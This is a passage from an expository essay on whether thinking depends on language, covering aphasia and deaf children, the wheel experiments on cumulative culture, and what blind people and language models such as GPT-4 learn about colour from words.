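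If some patients reason normally with hardly any language, then reasoning doesn't strictly require language, however many other patients do badly. But the others' poor scores may still be a sign that language normally helps, and experiments on healthy people suggest that it does. Lupyan and colleagues report that people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and that a distracting verbal task makes it harder to learn rules or concentrate on one feature. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that some of these effects can't be confidently attributed to the language network. Any distracting task uses up attention, so the fairest experiments compare the verbal task with an equally demanding one without words.

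Differences in time to adapt may explain much of the remaining conflict. A verbal distraction takes away a person's usual method for a few minutes, too briefly to develop another, whereas S.A. had had about twelve years to adapt when Varley and colleagues tested him. The distraction experiments are therefore evidence about what people ordinarily rely on, and aphasia is evidence about what they can manage without.

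People who never talk to themselves silently would be a further test, but psychologists dispute whether they exist. Nedergaard and Lupyan presented four studies in 2024 as evidence that some people have no inner speech, and Lind replied in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated this. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026) discusses the dispute.

### Growing up without a language

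Everyone in the studies of aphasia learned a language as a child and lost it as an adult. Their cases test the support claim, that a person needs language while thinking, and are strong evidence against a need for whole sentences. They can't test the origin claim, that language helped to build the abilities. Kean and colleagues say their research doesn't address how children learn to reason.

Lupyan and colleagues centre their reply on this point. They argue that as people become expert in a language, the brain starts to process its sounds and grammar in specialised areas. Those areas can be separate from the ones used for reasoning, even though language did much to shape the reasoning. A clear precedent is the patch of cortex that comes to specialise in written words when people learn to read.

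The reply is logically sound, but it makes the origin claim hard to refute with evidence from adults. The best evidence has to come from people who missed out on language early in life. Some deaf children of hearing parents spend years with little or no language because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Lupyan and colleagues report that those without a conventional sign language do poorly on theory of mind and spatial tasks. Adults with aphasia, however, show no marked difficulty with theory of mind. Together, these findings suggest that children learn about other minds largely through language and can then reason about them without it. Lupyan and colleagues propose that children learn this way because people mostly find out what others think by being told.

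The tests may exaggerate the children's difficulty. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, questions whether low scores on false-belief tasks show that deaf people who learned language late understand others less well. Fedorenko and colleagues stress that such people can still learn mathematics, understand relations and chains of causes, and build rich knowledge of the world, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. They accept that the lack of language does harm, but they attribute the harm to the information these children miss.

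Both sides expect deaf children without a language to fall behind, but they disagree about why. One way to separate the explanations is to give children a word and keep everything else the same. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies in which children solved problems about relative size after an adult called the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". The labels gave the children almost no information they couldn't see for themselves, but drew their attention to the relation that matters. Lupyan and colleagues think vocabulary does this on a large scale.

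Fedorenko and colleagues are sceptical partly because the language network is already distinct from the reasoning networks in young children. But the scans they cite show this by about the age of four, after children have had years of practice with language. They list as an open question what these areas do before a child learns to speak, because toddlers are very hard to scan precisely. On the view of Lupyan and colleagues, language would do most to build reasoning during this early period, which few brain imaging studies have covered.

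### The same dispute about machines

Mahowald and colleagues apply the evidence from the brain to language models. They distinguish formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using the language to do things in the world. Someone with formal competence knows to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", although "bedroom" is the nearer noun. Functional competence also takes knowledge and reasoning, such as when working out whether a fifteen-year-old can go to a bar.

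People easily mistake fluency for thought because anyone who talks fluently can usually think as well, so a fluent machine seems intelligent. Brain disorders show that language can also survive when reasoning is impaired. Fedorenko and colleagues note that people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have some degree of intellectual disability but handle words and grammar almost normally. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had nearly mastered the form of English but were inconsistent at using it. They noted that developers were adding specialised training and outside tools to compensate.

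Models have since become much better at reasoning, so the verdict is out of date, but the distinction may still hold. Mahowald and colleagues allow that a machine might learn to think from text, because much human knowledge passes through language and a model can learn it there even if the thinking itself isn't linguistic. Lupyan and colleagues accept that models develop specialised circuits for grammar, but they object to treating a model's other skills as independent of language, since a model that diagnoses illnesses learned to do so mainly from text.

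Benjamin Riley went further in an essay for *The Verge*, using the work of Fedorenko and colleagues to argue that systems built on language can't think. The blogger rollofthedice2 disputes this in *The Larger Language Mistake*, with good reason. The human brain handles language and reasoning in different places, but we can infer little from that about what a different kind of system can learn from text.

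Rothschild thinks the success of language models is also evidence about people. He argues that programs trained extensively on language are the only ones that reason well across many subjects, such as physical causes, numbers and people's aims. Programs trained without it have excelled at narrower tasks, such as playing Go or recognising faces. Knowing a language doesn't by itself explain this. Language models usually give a sensible answer when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, but one can imagine a program that replies in perfect English that birds build nests in many states.

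His explanation is that language reduces the computation reasoning requires enough to make it practical. "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million at ordinary video-call quality. The sentence leaves out the thief's coat and the colour of the wall but keeps the fact that matters to the owner. A program predicting the next word therefore has far fewer possibilities to consider than one predicting the next frame of a video.

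Rothschild draws only limited conclusions about people from language models. Models receive the abstractions in language ready-made, from far more text than anyone could read. People and animals learn about objects, causes and other creatures without words, and probably start life with some of that knowledge. He claims that language makes some kinds of reasoning much easier, which is compatible with S.A.'s scores at 78. The models show that a learner can get general reasoning from a large body of text, which makes it more plausible that children get some of theirs the same way.

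He also says what would prove him wrong about machines, such as a program that learned from video alone, without any language in its training, to continue a scene in a way that made sense of the people and objects in it. In a note added in 2026, he says that if he were writing now he would need to discuss newer systems that learn from video, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, but that he doesn't expect them to change the basic argument.

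## A wheel improved by people who did not understand it

People often use good techniques without knowing why they work. A hunting bow performs well only if its maker gets many things right at once, but the maker can copy a proven design without being able to explain it. Cumulative culture is the build-up of such knowledge and technique over generations, beyond what one person could invent. Some researchers explain it mainly by our ability to reason about causes, which lets us design better tools than other animals can. Others think each generation keeps and copies the changes that happen to work, whether or not anyone understands them. If copying explains most of the improvement, toolmakers owe much of their ability to the people who came before them.

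Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the copying explanation in Lille, in northern France, and published the results in 2019.

### Twenty-five tries at a wheel

The researchers built a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each. A weight could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 12 × 12 × 12 × 12, or 20,736, possible arrangements. University students chose the positions on a computer. An experimenter then set the real wheel to match and let it roll one metre down a sloping track.

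Each student had five tries at making the wheel go faster. The students formed 14 chains of five, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The students never met, but their pay depended partly on how well the next student did, which gave them a reason to pass on good wheels.

A wheel with its weights near the axle is easier to set spinning. Extra weight at the top and on the downhill side also helps, because it falls as the wheel starts to turn and gives the wheel a push. But moving a weight outwards to get that push makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best arrangement is a compromise.

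The first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour with their last wheel, or about 29 seconds per metre. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds per metre. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap in four handovers.

After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Although the wheels had improved a great deal by the fifth students, those students understood them no better than the first had. The fifth students got 4.5 right on average and the first got 4.6, where guessing would give 3.3.

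This can happen because each student can copy the faster of the two inherited wheels, move a weight and see what happens. If the change slows the wheel, the next student can see that from the speed and ignore it. The students also had sensible hunches. They mostly kept their wheels balanced or heavier at the top and front, which the researchers think sped up the improvement. The researchers didn't give anyone all 25 tries, so we can't tell whether a chain does better than one persistent person, as the definition of cumulative culture requires.

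### Passing on a theory

In another 14 chains, the students also wrote a theory for the next person. It had to be under 340 characters and begin "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding again barely changed, though the last students in these chains did slightly better than those in the chains without theories.

The theories did affect what people tried. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 read that the weights should be close to the axle, 17 read that the wheel should be heavier at the top and front, and 6 read both. The other 18 received nothing relevant. Students who had read about the axle made compact, balanced wheels. In the test, they did better than students without a theory on questions about the axle but worse on questions about balance. Students who had read about the top and front did better on balance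 but worse on the axle.

The researchers attribute this to what the students had seen. Even in the chains without theories, students who happened to build only balanced wheels did worse on the questions about balance, presumably because they had never watched an unbalanced wheel roll. A true theory passed on in words could therefore still do harm by narrowing what the next student tried. In this experiment the gain and the loss cancelled out because only two principles mattered. A bow depends on many more, so understanding one of them better probably wouldn't make up for neglecting the rest.

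### Did understanding really stay the same?

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, thinks that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave, matters more than the Lille results suggest. His team noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer in the test. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time. For *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team built its own copy of the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option. This time, understanding rose along with speed. The flaw in the original test would have lowered scores all along the chain, so it is more likely to have partly obscured an improvement than to have hidden one completely.

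In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster, and scores on the original questions rose only slightly. But the researchers also marked the written theories from 0 to 4, and these improved over the first four people in each chain. The fifth wrote a worse theory, probably because they knew nobody would read it. People who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels, while scores on the questions were unrelated to speed. The researchers conclude that the questions were a poor test because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

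In the Gothenburg chains, everyone after the first participant read the previous person's theory, so some of the improvement may have come from copying. Participants could keep a good explanation and add to it, much as they could keep a good wheel and move a weight.

*Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far* is Derex and Boyd's reply to Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud. They say they claimed only that a technology can improve without its users coming to understand it better, not that reasoning plays no part in cumulative culture. The Lille results still support this claim, but the later experiments make it doubtful that people usually improve a technology without coming to understand it better.

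Reasoning may also help people copy. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) tested chains of participants who received incomplete or degraded information, and argues that people use reasoning to rebuild what is missing. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, found that teaching helped people improve their baskets but wasn't essential. However, it warns that working backwards from a finished object becomes less plausible the harder it is to see how the object works.

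### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, apply the same idea to whole societies. They argue that inventions don't depend on a lone genius, just as thoughts don't depend on one particular neuron. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each discovered natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. On this account, new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of what different people already know, and a society is a "collective brain" even though most of its members, unlike the groups that took intelligence tests together, never meet.

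The comparison with neurons has the same weakness here as it did with the sailors on the *Palau*. The account is more useful for its predictions. A society should keep and improve more skills if people can learn from many others, copy accurately, and produce results varied enough to include some improvements.

Henrich set out the reasoning in a 2004 model. Suppose every learner copies the most skilled person in the group. Copying is difficult, so learners fall short of that person by an average amount α, and their results are spread out by an amount β. In a large group, though, a few learners may do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. With the lopsided bell curve that Henrich used, the best of *N* learners will on average differ from the old expert by

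β ln *N* − α

The skill therefore holds steady when *N* = e^(α/β). If the average shortfall is five times the spread, the group needs about 148 learners. If better teaching reduces the shortfall to four times the spread, about 55 are enough. In a smaller group, the best learner of each generation tends to be a little worse than the best of the previous one.

Muthukrishna and Henrich report a laboratory experiment that fits this prediction. Chains of learners began with experts, and skill fell faster and further when learners had fewer people to learn from. Muthukrishna and Henrich also warn that too much contact can make everyone do the same thing, which leaves less variety to choose from. Hutchins's simulated networks had a similar problem when they influenced one another too strongly from the start.

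### Bows and kayaks in north-west Greenland

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, live in the far north-west of Greenland. According to *Introducing the North Water*, they no longer had bows and arrows, kayaks or leisters (fishing spears) when outsiders from the south met them early in the nineteenth century. Their population was also very small. One visitor counted 140 people in the 1850s, and another only about a hundred in the early 1860s.

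Around that time, about 16 people arrived from Baffin Island, across the water to the west. *Living in an oasis* traces the journey of their leader, Qillarsuaq, who seems to have set out after a killing in the 1840s and fled north after committing another. In 1903 one of the immigrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen what they had taught the Inughuit: how to shoot with bows, spear salmon, build kayaks and hunt from them, and make snow houses with long entrance tunnels.

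This is one person's memory after about forty years, and immigrants may exaggerate what they brought. But if it is broadly right, the Inughuit hadn't given up these tools for lack of prey, because there were plenty of reindeer and salmon. They had lacked anyone who knew the techniques, but could learn them from a demonstration. Derex and Boyd think a person would be very unlikely to work out how to build an Inuit kayak from a pile of driftwood and sealskins, and add that a kayak is useless in the Arctic without warm clothes and harpoons.

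The evidence for the loss is much better than the evidence for its cause. An epidemic that killed the most skilled people may have been responsible. If so, it was an earlier one than those *Introducing the North Water* mentions, which came later in the century, after the bows and kayaks had gone.

### Tasmania and the size of toolkits

Henrich developed his model to explain why people in Tasmania lost their more complex skills after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He argued that the Tasmanians had too few people to learn from to maintain those skills.

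Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this explanation. They say that bone points are the only tool the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make.

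They also criticise the model itself. In small societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents rather than from the most skilled person in the group. If they learned only from a parent, the effect of population size would disappear. People can also make up for a poor start with more practice. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, only two found that larger populations had more complex tools or practices. Even that pattern might exist because large societies have specialists, who have more time to practise.

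The evidence is still mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard, who led the study, later helped write the critique. Among hunter-gatherers, however, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does, according to *Expanding the causal menu*. Henrich and others disputed the critique, and the critics replied.

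Population size is probably one influence among several, and weaker than the model implies. But a group of any size will lose a skill if the people who have it die before anyone else learns it. Specialisation can increase this risk. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* models how specialists allow a society a more complex culture but make that culture easier to lose. It suggests that the Norse settlement in Greenland, with perhaps a few thousand people at its peak, was too small to keep up its specialised way of life after contact with other Norse populations declined.

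### What a skill needs in order to last

How people pass on a skill affects how much of it survives. Someone who watches an expert can learn movements that are hard to describe. *Children and innovation* quotes the anthropologist Asen Balikci, who reported that the Netsilik Inuit learned entirely by watching, with no formal teaching.

Learners who copy faithfully can also preserve steps that nobody can justify. For example, cooks leach and toast bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, to make it safe. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that small amounts do serious harm over time but can't be tasted. A clever cook who left out a step to save work would notice nothing wrong, so copying is safer here than relying on one's own judgment.

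Someone who has only copied a technique may not know what to do when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who know why a technique works are better able to adapt it to new materials or tasks. People usually need speech to learn these reasons, and speech also lets them describe rare events and distant places. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* notes that the Cree and Inuit knew the Hudson Bay region well enough to help scientists assess how development would affect it. But people can pass on wrong or partial reasons, as the students in Lille did, and spoken knowledge disappears if nobody remembers it.

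Writing can preserve exact measurements through a break of many generations. In Henrich's model, anything that makes copying more accurate reduces α, so a society with good records should need fewer people to maintain a skill. But a written guide to kayaks would convey the length of the frame better than the feel of a tight seam. Colour is an easier case for studying how much text can convey about things a reader has never experienced.

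Records also need people who can read them. For about fourteen centuries nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs. They were deciphered in the 1820s because the Rosetta Stone had the same decree in Greek and some scholars knew Coptic, the last form of the Egyptian language. The inscriptions had always contained information, but they couldn't solve a problem or pursue a goal, so by the definition used here they had no intelligence. They could restore lost knowledge only to people who already knew a great deal. Likewise, the best settings for the wheel are four meaningless numbers to anyone who doesn't know what they refer to. A language or a body of writing can outlast any one user, but it remains an ability only while somebody can still use it.

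## Colour learned from words: what blind people and language models know

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought that someone who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose "yellow" meant the way a marigold feels. Colour is a good test of what language contains about things the learner has not sensed. People born blind can feel the shape of a bowl but can't sense its colour, so they depend on what other people say and write about it. A language model trained only on text depends on words even more, because it has no senses.

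### What people born blind get right

People born blind know a good deal about how colours relate to one another. According to *Consensus Paper*, they know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange colours in a circle. Their knowledge of the colours of particular objects is patchier. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which every sighted participant said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, but only half of the blind participants did. Most blind people do know that school buses are yellow, which they can only have learned as a stated fact.

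Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has studied how blind people learn such things. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals in three ways: by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' piles matched closely for shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but poorly for colour (0.35). If blind people mostly remembered descriptions, the groups should have agreed best on colour, which was by far the easiest to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with one or two words, and mostly the same words, while their labels for shapes were long and varied.

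The blind participants' other answers suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said that elephants do, which is a sensible guess about a mammal. More than half said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

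Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people learn about appearance mainly by inferring it from the kind of thing an object is. This works for feathers but not for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. They can't entirely exclude Locke's explanation, that a blind person has felt round things and so can make use of the word "round", but has nothing to attach to "white". They also allow that people may talk about animals' colours less than one would think, but know of no evidence for this.

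Blind people do much better with manufactured objects, whose colour often has a purpose. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours each of 60 objects would have. Half were things that work better with many colours, such as a fairy tale book, and each was paired with an object of the same shape that doesn't need them, such as an instruction manual. Both groups guessed more colours for the first kind, by about the same margin, but their explanations differed. A sighted participant mentioned the fairy tale books at home, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention".

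So words teach blind people the colours of particular things, and also what kinds of thing there are and what the makers of objects want. A blind person can use that knowledge to work out the appearance of an unfamiliar object. Hauptman and colleagues point out that this takes less memory than learning every fact separately. The inference also supports a qualified form of the origin claim, because blind people draw the conclusion themselves from premises they learned through other people's words.

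Blind people can know the colours of things without using that knowledge as sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants correctly named the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour to sort them into groups. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who went blind early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. Blind and sighted people also seem to store colour knowledge differently in the brain. In a scanning study reviewed in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, brain activity reflected the similarity between colours in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related areas of blind people.

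### Comparing two maps of colour

Researchers can ask a language model the same questions as a person, but a model that calls bananas yellow may only be repeating a common phrase. A better test is whether the model has the whole arrangement of colours right. The usual method is to collect ratings of how similar each pair of colours is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare the model's ratings with people's. Suppose the results for four colours are these:

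| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Yellow and green | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Green and blue | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Blue and red | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Red and green | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Yellow and blue | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Subtracting each similarity rating from 1 gives a distance. For people, neighbouring colours are 0.6 apart and opposite ones 0.85. The colours can't all lie on a straight line, because spacing them 0.6 apart would put red and blue 1.8 apart instead of 0.6. They fit the corners of a square with sides of 0.6, whose opposite corners are about 0.85 apart. With more colours, the square fills out into the colour wheel. The wheel reflects human vision rather than the physics of light, since red and violet look rather alike despite being at opposite ends of the spectrum. The model's six ratings correlate with people's at 0.87, so its map is roughly right, although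 it puts blue a little too far from red.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) was an early comparison of this kind, based on models' internal numbers rather than ratings. It took the numbers that models such as BERT assigned to 18 common colour words and compared the distances between them with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space built to match human perception. The two orderings agreed more than expected by chance, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.26 for BERT, where 1 would be perfect.

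They also fitted a formula that converted the models' numbers into CIELAB positions. It worked well, but a formula fitted to simple counts of which words appear near each colour word worked almost as well. Much of the information was therefore available from simple patterns of word use. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few examples that paired colour names with numerical codes, and found that the largest could then name other colours.

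Later models do far better. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate the similarity of all 91 pairs of 14 colours, ten times each. Its average ratings correlated at 0.89 with a classic set of human ratings, and a map made from GPT-4's averages was recognisably the colour wheel. GPT-4 matched people about equally well on the pitch of musical notes (0.92), but less well on consonants (0.57), the sounds of different instruments (0.42) and taste, where the older GPT-3.5 did best (0.54).

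These numbers overstate what the models learned from words about colour. The models received colours as hex codes, the six-character labels that web pages use. Each pair of characters gives the amount of red, green or blue light, so #FF0000 is pure red. Screens mix those three lights because they suit the human eye, so a model could produce fairly good ratings by comparing the characters. The human colour ratings were also old and published, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. That can't explain the result for pitch, because Marjieh and colleagues had collected those ratings themselves. The models rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do, although one note has twice the frequency of the other.

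In their test of colour names, GPT-4 received the same hex codes with instructions in English or in Russian, which has separate basic words for darker blue (*sínij*) and lighter blue (*golubój*). In Russian, it divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers do. Comparing the characters in the codes would not have produced that difference, so this result is harder to explain away. GPT-4 did not match people exactly, and chose "turquoise" for 46 of 330 colours when people chose it for only 15.

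### How text carries colour

A corpus contains many statements such as "the sky is blue", but people don't mention an object's colours in proportion to how common they are. They don't need to say that a banana is yellow, but they may mention that one is green. According to Hauptman and colleagues, smaller language models call bananas green as a result, which blind people don't. Larger models name colours much as sighted people would, and GPT-4 correctly describes aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink.

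Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, studied links between colours and adjectives with a program much simpler than GPT-4, which represents each word by the words that appear near it. It predicted the links that both blind and sighted English speakers reported. The program learned these links mostly from the neighbours that words share, rather than from the words appearing together. "Red" and "fast" might seldom occur together, for example, but both could occur near "engine" and "race". Fiction was the most useful training text, and a program trained on it predicted people's answers better than GPT-4 did. So the kind of text matters as well as the amount, and fiction may record associations that encyclopedias leave out.

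The study of colourful objects hints that models and blind people learn from similar material. Hauptman and colleagues also put their questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. They looked at how many more colours each answerer gave to, say, the fairy tale book than to the instruction manual. GPT-4's differences correlated with those of blind people at 0.60, but with those of sighted people at only 0.23, too weak to distinguish from chance. Asked to justify its answer about instruction manuals, GPT-4 referred to "most I've seen", a phrase it had picked up from sighted people along with the facts.

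It is unclear whether GPT-4 also makes inferences from purpose. It was trained on so much text, and can store so much of it, that it could be relying on descriptions of very similar objects. It gave an outlandish number of colours for scrapbooking tape, which might be a sign of this, but one odd answer isn't much evidence.

### Where text falls short

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of words. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the results with existing ratings by thousands of people. Seven scales covered qualities not directly tied to the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much a person experiences what the word refers to through a particular sense, including sensation inside the body. The other five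 measured how much a person experiences it through actions of the hands, feet, head, mouth or torso.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's any less than two people's ratings resembled each other. Across the four models, they found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven non-bodily scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 did best, matching people on all seven non-bodily scales, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement.

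This gradient is expected if text contains more information about what things mean to people than about how it feels to handle them. A novel may mention that a character loved roses, but hardly ever how much she used her torso to pick them. A model's success on these tests shows that the information was in its training data, but a failure doesn't show that it was absent, because the model may have missed it or used the scale badly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' sensory judgments. Perhaps the models had already learned much of the structure and only needed to learn how people use the scale. But the ratings also gave the models new information about human bodies, so the result doesn't settle what ordinary text contains.

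Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*. The people who wrote the text had senses, and if their language encodes much of what they sensed, researchers can't cleanly distinguish between knowledge gained from language and knowledge gained through the body.

### What pictures add

Xu and colleagues classed GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as models that had also learned from images, and GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as models that had learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across scales, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

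It is hard to be sure that the pictures were responsible, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways and OpenAI has not published the details of its training. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over older models was no larger for colour than for pitch, where pictures shouldn't help, and attributed the gain to richer text. Descriptions of GPT-4 also vary, since Hauptman and colleagues treat their version as text-only and Xu and colleagues don't.

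Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, made a cleaner comparison with two versions of the open-weight model Qwen-3. The two were the same size and similar in design, but one had learned from text and the other from text and images. Both rated how strongly each of 71 colours goes with each of 70 concepts, from carrots to justice. On average, the text-only version's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.39, and the other version's at 0.50. The improvement seems real but moderate, and part of it may come from the test itself, because the second version was shown a patch of the colour when it answered.

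With GPT-4, the same researchers found that replacing hex codes with coloured patches made no reliable difference. Giving it both raised its correlation with human ratings from about 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human raters. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that codes work so well because web pages contain instructions for drawing pictures, with exact colours, next to sentences about what the pictures show. Web text therefore contains more than what people say. It includes something like a sense of colour in written form, which blind people do not get from listening to a conversation.

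Words can also add to what a network learns from images. Lupyan and colleagues cite work in which adding language to networks trained on images made their representations much more like those of people, presumably because words carry information about which differences between pictures matter to us.

### The octopus

All of this evidence concerns whether a model gives the right answers. Some researchers think a system trained on text could do so without understanding any of them, because nothing ties its words to the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this grounding objection with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. Once it can do this well, it cuts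 the cable and poses as one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

The story did not hold up as a prediction about language models. A chatbot will give sensible advice about bears, partly because its corpus is far larger than two people's letters and includes plenty about bears and sticks. But Bender and Koller also use the story to make a claim about meaning, which better answers don't refute. They hold that the meaning of a sentence is a relation between the words and something outside language, such as what the speaker is trying to get done, and that no quantity of words alone contains that relation.

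The map of four colours illustrates the worry. If the square is rotated by a quarter turn, so that red moves to yellow's corner and every other colour moves round with it, all six distances people gave are still correct. The ratings therefore fix how the colours relate but not which one is which. Sighted people can tell by looking. A learner with only text has other clues, such as that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, but these connect "red" to more words. With enough such clues, probably only one arrangement will fit, so the learner could know everything that can be said about red. Like a person born blind, it still wouldn't know what red looks like.

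Blind people are therefore a useful comparison, although unlike the octopus, they can feel heat, pick up a tomato and ask somebody what colour it is. No sensible person would deny that a blind woman who talks about red tomatoes understands what she is saying. A critic of language models then has to explain why lacking every sense removes understanding if lacking one doesn't. One answer is that her colour words get their meaning from other words, which are grounded in touch and hearing, whereas a text-only model has no grounded words to start from. *Language writ large* states this version of the objection, but suggests that models do so well anyway because language at a very large scale has regularities that limit what can sensibly be said.

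David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that a thinker could have no senses. Such a "pure thinker" might still reason about mathematics or wonder whether anything else existed. If so, the lack of senses doesn't by itself show that a language model can't think. The argument doesn't show that any existing model does think, and it leaves room for thoughts that only a creature with senses can have. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* takes a similar line and treats the issue as an empirical question of whether ungrounded models explain human behaviour worse for the concepts where grounding ought to matter. The results for movement words suggest that they do, at least somewhat.

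### Meaning without reference

Leif Weatherby rejects the objection from the opposite side in *Language Machines* (2025). According to Henry Farrell's review of the book, *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (Programmable Mutter), most theories of meaning assume a "ladder of reference", in which every word gets its meaning through other words and the bottom rung touches the world. Weatherby draws on structuralism, a school of linguistics which holds that signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs. He thinks language models, whose tokens relate only to other tokens, have shown that a working language doesn't need the bottom rung, though he doesn't deny that reality exists.

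The colour results partly support his view, since a program that knows only which words occur together can recover a fair amount of the human colour map. But they don't show that the relations between words are independent of the world. Fiction links red with heat because writers have seen fires, and if fire had always been blue in the English-speaking world, the relations between English words would be different. So reference shaped the text, even though it may be missing from the model. This seems compatible with the claim that a reader can get the meaning from the relations alone, but not with the stronger claim that language operates on its own.

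According to Farrell, Weatherby thinks much of what we credit to individual minds actually happens in shared systems of signs, which agrees with the social view of intelligence. But he also holds that linguistic creativity is quite separate from intelligence and that a model of a language can no more acquire goals than English can, which is hard to reconcile with that view. The claim about goals is plausible for a base model, which only continues text. It is much less clear for a model that developers have trained further to finish tasks, since that training adds something that isn't in English.

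### Whose thinking the model learns

The roboticist Sergey Levine, of the University of California, Berkeley, asks why models have learned so much more from text than from video, although video contains vastly more information about the physical world. In the essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he suggests that people who write have already looked at the world, decided what matters and recorded their conclusions, so a model that predicts their text partly reconstructs their thinking. A model trained on video has to find the structure unaided. Levine compares the internet to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, except that the shadows on the internet are those of human minds.

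Colour fits this account well. The spectrum is continuous, and speakers of English and Russian divided it into named colours in slightly different places. A language model trained on their text learns these divisions without having to work them out itself. Blind people also learn them from language, which is why they know that orange is next to red.

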